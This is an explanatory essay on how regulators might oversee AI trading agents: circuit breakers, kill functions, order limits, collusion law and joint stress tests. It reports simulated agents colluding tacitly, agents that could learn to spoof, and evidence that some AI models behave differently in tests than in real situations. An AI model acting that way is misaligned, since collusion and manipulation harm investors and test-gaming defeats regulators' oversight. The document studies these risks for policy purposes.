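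China had the worst experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. On the fourth day the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, including worries about the currency, so the rule may have caused only part of the selling.

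The American exchanges' own review of March 2020 concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without doing harm. The review is only limited evidence against a magnet effect, because three of the four pauses came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time to observe how traders behaved as the market approached the threshold.

Nobody appears to have tested how learned agents behave near a circuit breaker. An agent trained in a simulator that includes trading pauses could learn to sell ahead of them, and one trained without them might not react to an approaching pause. Regulators can't assume that a threshold that works for people will work as well for agents that have learned where it is.

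### Stopping one faulty agent

In the United States, the main rule on faulty orders is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, in force since 2011. Before sending orders to an exchange, a broker with direct access must block any that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. It must also block orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. The checks apply whether an order came from a person or an agent.

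Knight Capital was already subject to the rule when its old code began sending orders in 2012, but its systems did not automatically stop trading when its positions passed the firm's own limits. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year, in the first case under the rule.

The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, are more detailed. A firm that trades by algorithm must:

- test a program before using it and before any substantial update;
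- limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages the program can send;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
- be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange at once (the "kill" function).

The firm must also tell regulators that it uses algorithms, and they can ask for a description of its strategies.

Most of these duties carry over well to learned agents. A size limit works even if nobody understands why an agent tried to sell a billion shares. In Citigroup's 2022 error, the trader clicked past hundreds of warnings, which shows the value of limits that nobody can dismiss.

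Testing carries over less well to learned agents. A firm knows when the code of an ordinary program has changed. But the supplier of a rented language model may update it without the firm changing anything, and a program that keeps learning from its trades changes every day. Firms would need to stay on one version of the model or repeat their tests on a schedule. Even then, the tests would cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

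Canceling orders also leaves the firm with whatever the program has already bought or sold. Most of Knight's losses came from closing such positions. If a kill function stopped thousands of agents that managed borrowed money, their owners would have to manage the positions themselves, probably when markets were already under stress.

### When every order looks normal

Checks on single orders can't detect many agents selling at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents each sold $30,000 worth of the same stock, or 300 shares. A broker would see nothing wrong with an order of that size, but together the agents were selling $12 million of the stock within minutes.

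A broker could cap the combined sales of its customers' agents, since it can see their orders. But a cap gives agents a reason to sell early, much as a circuit breaker does. If the broker lets agents sell only 20,000 shares a minute, the first 67 agents or so fill the quota and the rest have to wait while the price falls. Dividing each minute's quota among the waiting orders would weaken the incentive to be first. The broker would still need permission to delay some customers' orders, and it couldn't see the orders of agents at other brokers.

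In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks whether markets need guardrails that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She compares these to circuit breakers and kill switches but doesn't propose a design. To stop only the agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, and to stop only the faulty ones, it would also have to know which model each agent used.

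Stopping every agent would be simpler, but it might work badly in a market that relied on agents for much of its liquidity.

Breeden also asks whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. One way would be to penalize an agent for moving the price. This would discourage sudden sales, but it could also discourage trades that correct a wrong price. In Dou and colleagues' market, agents that held back their orders to limit their price impact acted like a cartel and left prices less accurate. Penalizing only sales during a fast fall would avoid some of this loss of accuracy, though a firm that adopted such a penalty alone might earn less than its competitors.

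### Finding out who uses what

European regulators already collect some of the information they would need to measure how much trading depends on one technology supplier. Firms must attach codes to their orders that identify the algorithm that made the trading decision and the one that carried it out. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms using the same language model will report different ones. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Linking the two sets of records could show how much trading depends on each supplier, although a contract with an AI company doesn't show which version of a model places the trades.

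A list of the models firms use would be most useful when a supplier releases a faulty update, because regulators could quickly find the affected firms. It would be a poor measure of how fragile the market is. In Kohli's simulation, the concentration of AI companies did not predict the worst falls, but agents' combined orders were informative. Regulators would therefore learn more from a report that also covered borrowing limits, stop-losses and other rules that force an agent to sell.

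Some firms would object to revealing so much. In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, proposed rules for automated traders that would have given it access to their source code. Traders feared for their trade secrets. In 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal and adopted general principles instead. Source code would be less useful for a learned agent anyway, since regulators can tell little about what a neural network will do from the code that runs it. They would learn more if they were allowed to test the agent.

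### Testing many agents together

A firm can test its own agent thoroughly and still miss how it behaves among other agents, as Gemini-3-Flash's role in the bubbles that Saxena and colleagues describe shows.

The Bank of England has run a similar test with human decision-makers. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. The Bank then told them how the others' responses would affect the market and asked again. Some firms had counted on borrowing that banks weren't willing to provide, a mismatch none of them could have discovered alone.

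A bank's staff can go through such an exercise only occasionally, but a regulator could run copies of trading agents through it thousands of times with different shocks. The difficulty is getting the agents that firms actually use, including their instructions and data feeds. Breeden also points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations. An agent that sells in an orderly way in a simulation might not do so in a real crash, so regulators would have to compare the test results with the agents' actual trades.

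The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is building a simulated market of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS overview *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will give language models portfolios to manage and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out which conditions make the models' decisions more alike. They will also test the agents under stress and try ways to shape their behavior.

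The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and no results appear to have come out since. The design should show whether language models act more alike than simple rules do, but the researchers would need to add a human comparison to show whether the models also act more alike than people. The project studies how agents divide money between investments over time, so its results may be more relevant to an episode like August 2007 than to a crash that lasts ten minutes.

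### Varied risk rules

Different risk settings are probably easier to arrange than different models, because a firm can vary its customers' stop-loss levels without using a worse model. Suppose a broker's app suggests selling after a 10% loss. If 10,000 customers who bought at about the same price accept, their agents will all sell together. If the app instead suggests a random level between 7% and 13% to each customer, the sales will be spread over a longer fall, giving buyers more time to respond.

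Varying the agents' settings can't by itself stop a selling loop if they all still sell in the end. Customers with a tighter limit will sometimes sell in a small dip while others hold, so the broker would have to explain why it treats similar customers differently. In Kohli's simulation, varied settings helped much more when agents used volatility limits than when they used rules that sell after a loss.

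### Collusion without an agreement

American antitrust law forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a prosecutor has to show some kind of agreement. Two firms don't break the law merely by independently keeping prices high because each expects the other to do the same. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement, but it still requires some contact between them and lets each firm adapt to what its rivals do.

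Neither approach fits Dou and colleagues' agents well. The agents exchanged no messages, and their owners need not have met. Each agent learned that large orders led to lower profits. An investigator could read every instruction the owners had written without finding any mention of cooperation. The law would be easier to apply if firms had agreed to use the same program, or if a supplier had sold it to them as a way to avoid competition.

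Rules against market manipulation have a similar problem with intent. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Prosecutors could show that intent in Navinder Sarao's case because he had asked a programmer for software to do it. An agent that learned to spoof by trial and error would leave no such request as evidence.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is better suited to learned agents because it defines manipulation partly by its effects. It covers trades that are likely to send misleading signals or that fix a price at an artificial level, and regulators can penalize them without proving intent. It could apply to planning agents that push a price up and then sell to trend-followers. It would be harder to apply to agents that only trade less than they would under competition, because not placing an order doesn't send a false signal.

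The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should look at how a pricing program behaves instead of how firms communicate. Courts could forbid programs that punish competitors for cutting prices, and investigators could detect such programs by feeding them invented market data. Dou and colleagues ran a similar test when they forced one agent to trade too much and watched how the other responded.

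Such a test would catch the agents in their quiet market but miss those in the noisy one, which earned high profits without punishing anybody. Colliard and colleagues' market makers would pass too. It seems unfair to penalize a firm because its program stopped learning too soon, so attracting more competitors is probably a better response in those cases. Regulators could still monitor the gap between dealers' prices and their costs, and investigate if it stayed wide long after a volatile period ended.

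### What regulators have said so far

Officials have moved from general warnings to research but have not yet set specific rules for learned trading agents. In May 2024, Hall's speech focused on the unpredictability of deep-learning models and the danger that programs built only to maximize profit would collude or destabilize markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *boe speech monsters in the deep* (2024). That November, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, listed correlated trading among the main ways AI could threaten the financial system, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents directed to maximize profit might converge on coordinated manipulation.

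None of them claimed this was already happening. On October 15, 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall described the Bank's job as monitoring, including watching for risks it hadn't thought of. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms and then with regulators.

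Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected this in a letter published in April 2026. The letter said the Bank was already running scenarios and simulations and would test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The disagreement is partly about whether the Bank's research counts as action, since it doesn't restrict what any firm can do.

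By June, Breeden was asking whether the rules were still adequate. Regulators have generally written them to apply equally to any technology, but she noted that regulators did not have autonomous agents in mind. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. But she judged that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Also in June, the Financial Stability Board began consulting on good practice for firms that adopt AI.

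Hall next spoke on the subject on November 11, in *Principals and Agents*, published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. He was warning about what agents could do, which doesn't contradict his evidence of the year before.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. It links the growth of AI to cyber and operational risks, and to firms' reliance on the same technology. It also describes hedge funds that have borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and cites market intelligence that their selling helped push up French borrowing costs. Limits on such borrowing would reduce forced selling whether people or agents chose the trades.

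### The case for waiting

Acting early could deprive investors of some of the benefits of automation. Trading programs made shares cheaper to trade in New York and closed gaps between exchange rates. A clumsy rule could undo these improvements on ordinary days to prevent a rare crash. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, for example, 400 Gemini agents in a calm market triggered the ten-minute freeze 2.4 times an hour, so they would be unable to trade for about 24 minutes of every hour. The DeepSeek agents would lose about six minutes. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but let prices fall further before the freeze began.

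Rules based on today's simulations could also be wrong. The best remedy in Kohli's market changed with the agents' selling rule, and Dou and colleagues' agents colluded in different ways depending on the amount of noise. Nobody yet knows which of these simulations real markets will resemble. China's circuit breaker failed quickly even though it was modeled on a rule that other countries have used for decades.

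A diversity of models would be especially hard to require. If one model is clearly the best, a regulator would have to decide which firms must use a different one, and an adviser with a duty to act in its clients' interests could hardly choose a worse model for the good of the market. A quota based on company names might achieve little anyway, since two trading apps may rent the same model, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

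Agent trading is still small, which is another reason not to hurry, but it could grow faster than regulators write rules. If regulators wait for clear evidence, they may also end up acting only after a crash, as they did in 1987 and 2010.

The objections are weaker against collecting data and testing agents together, because neither restricts anyone's trading. Both would take up firms' time and require them to trust regulators with commercial secrets. Waiting also has a drawback, because records that nobody keeps now won't be available after a crash.
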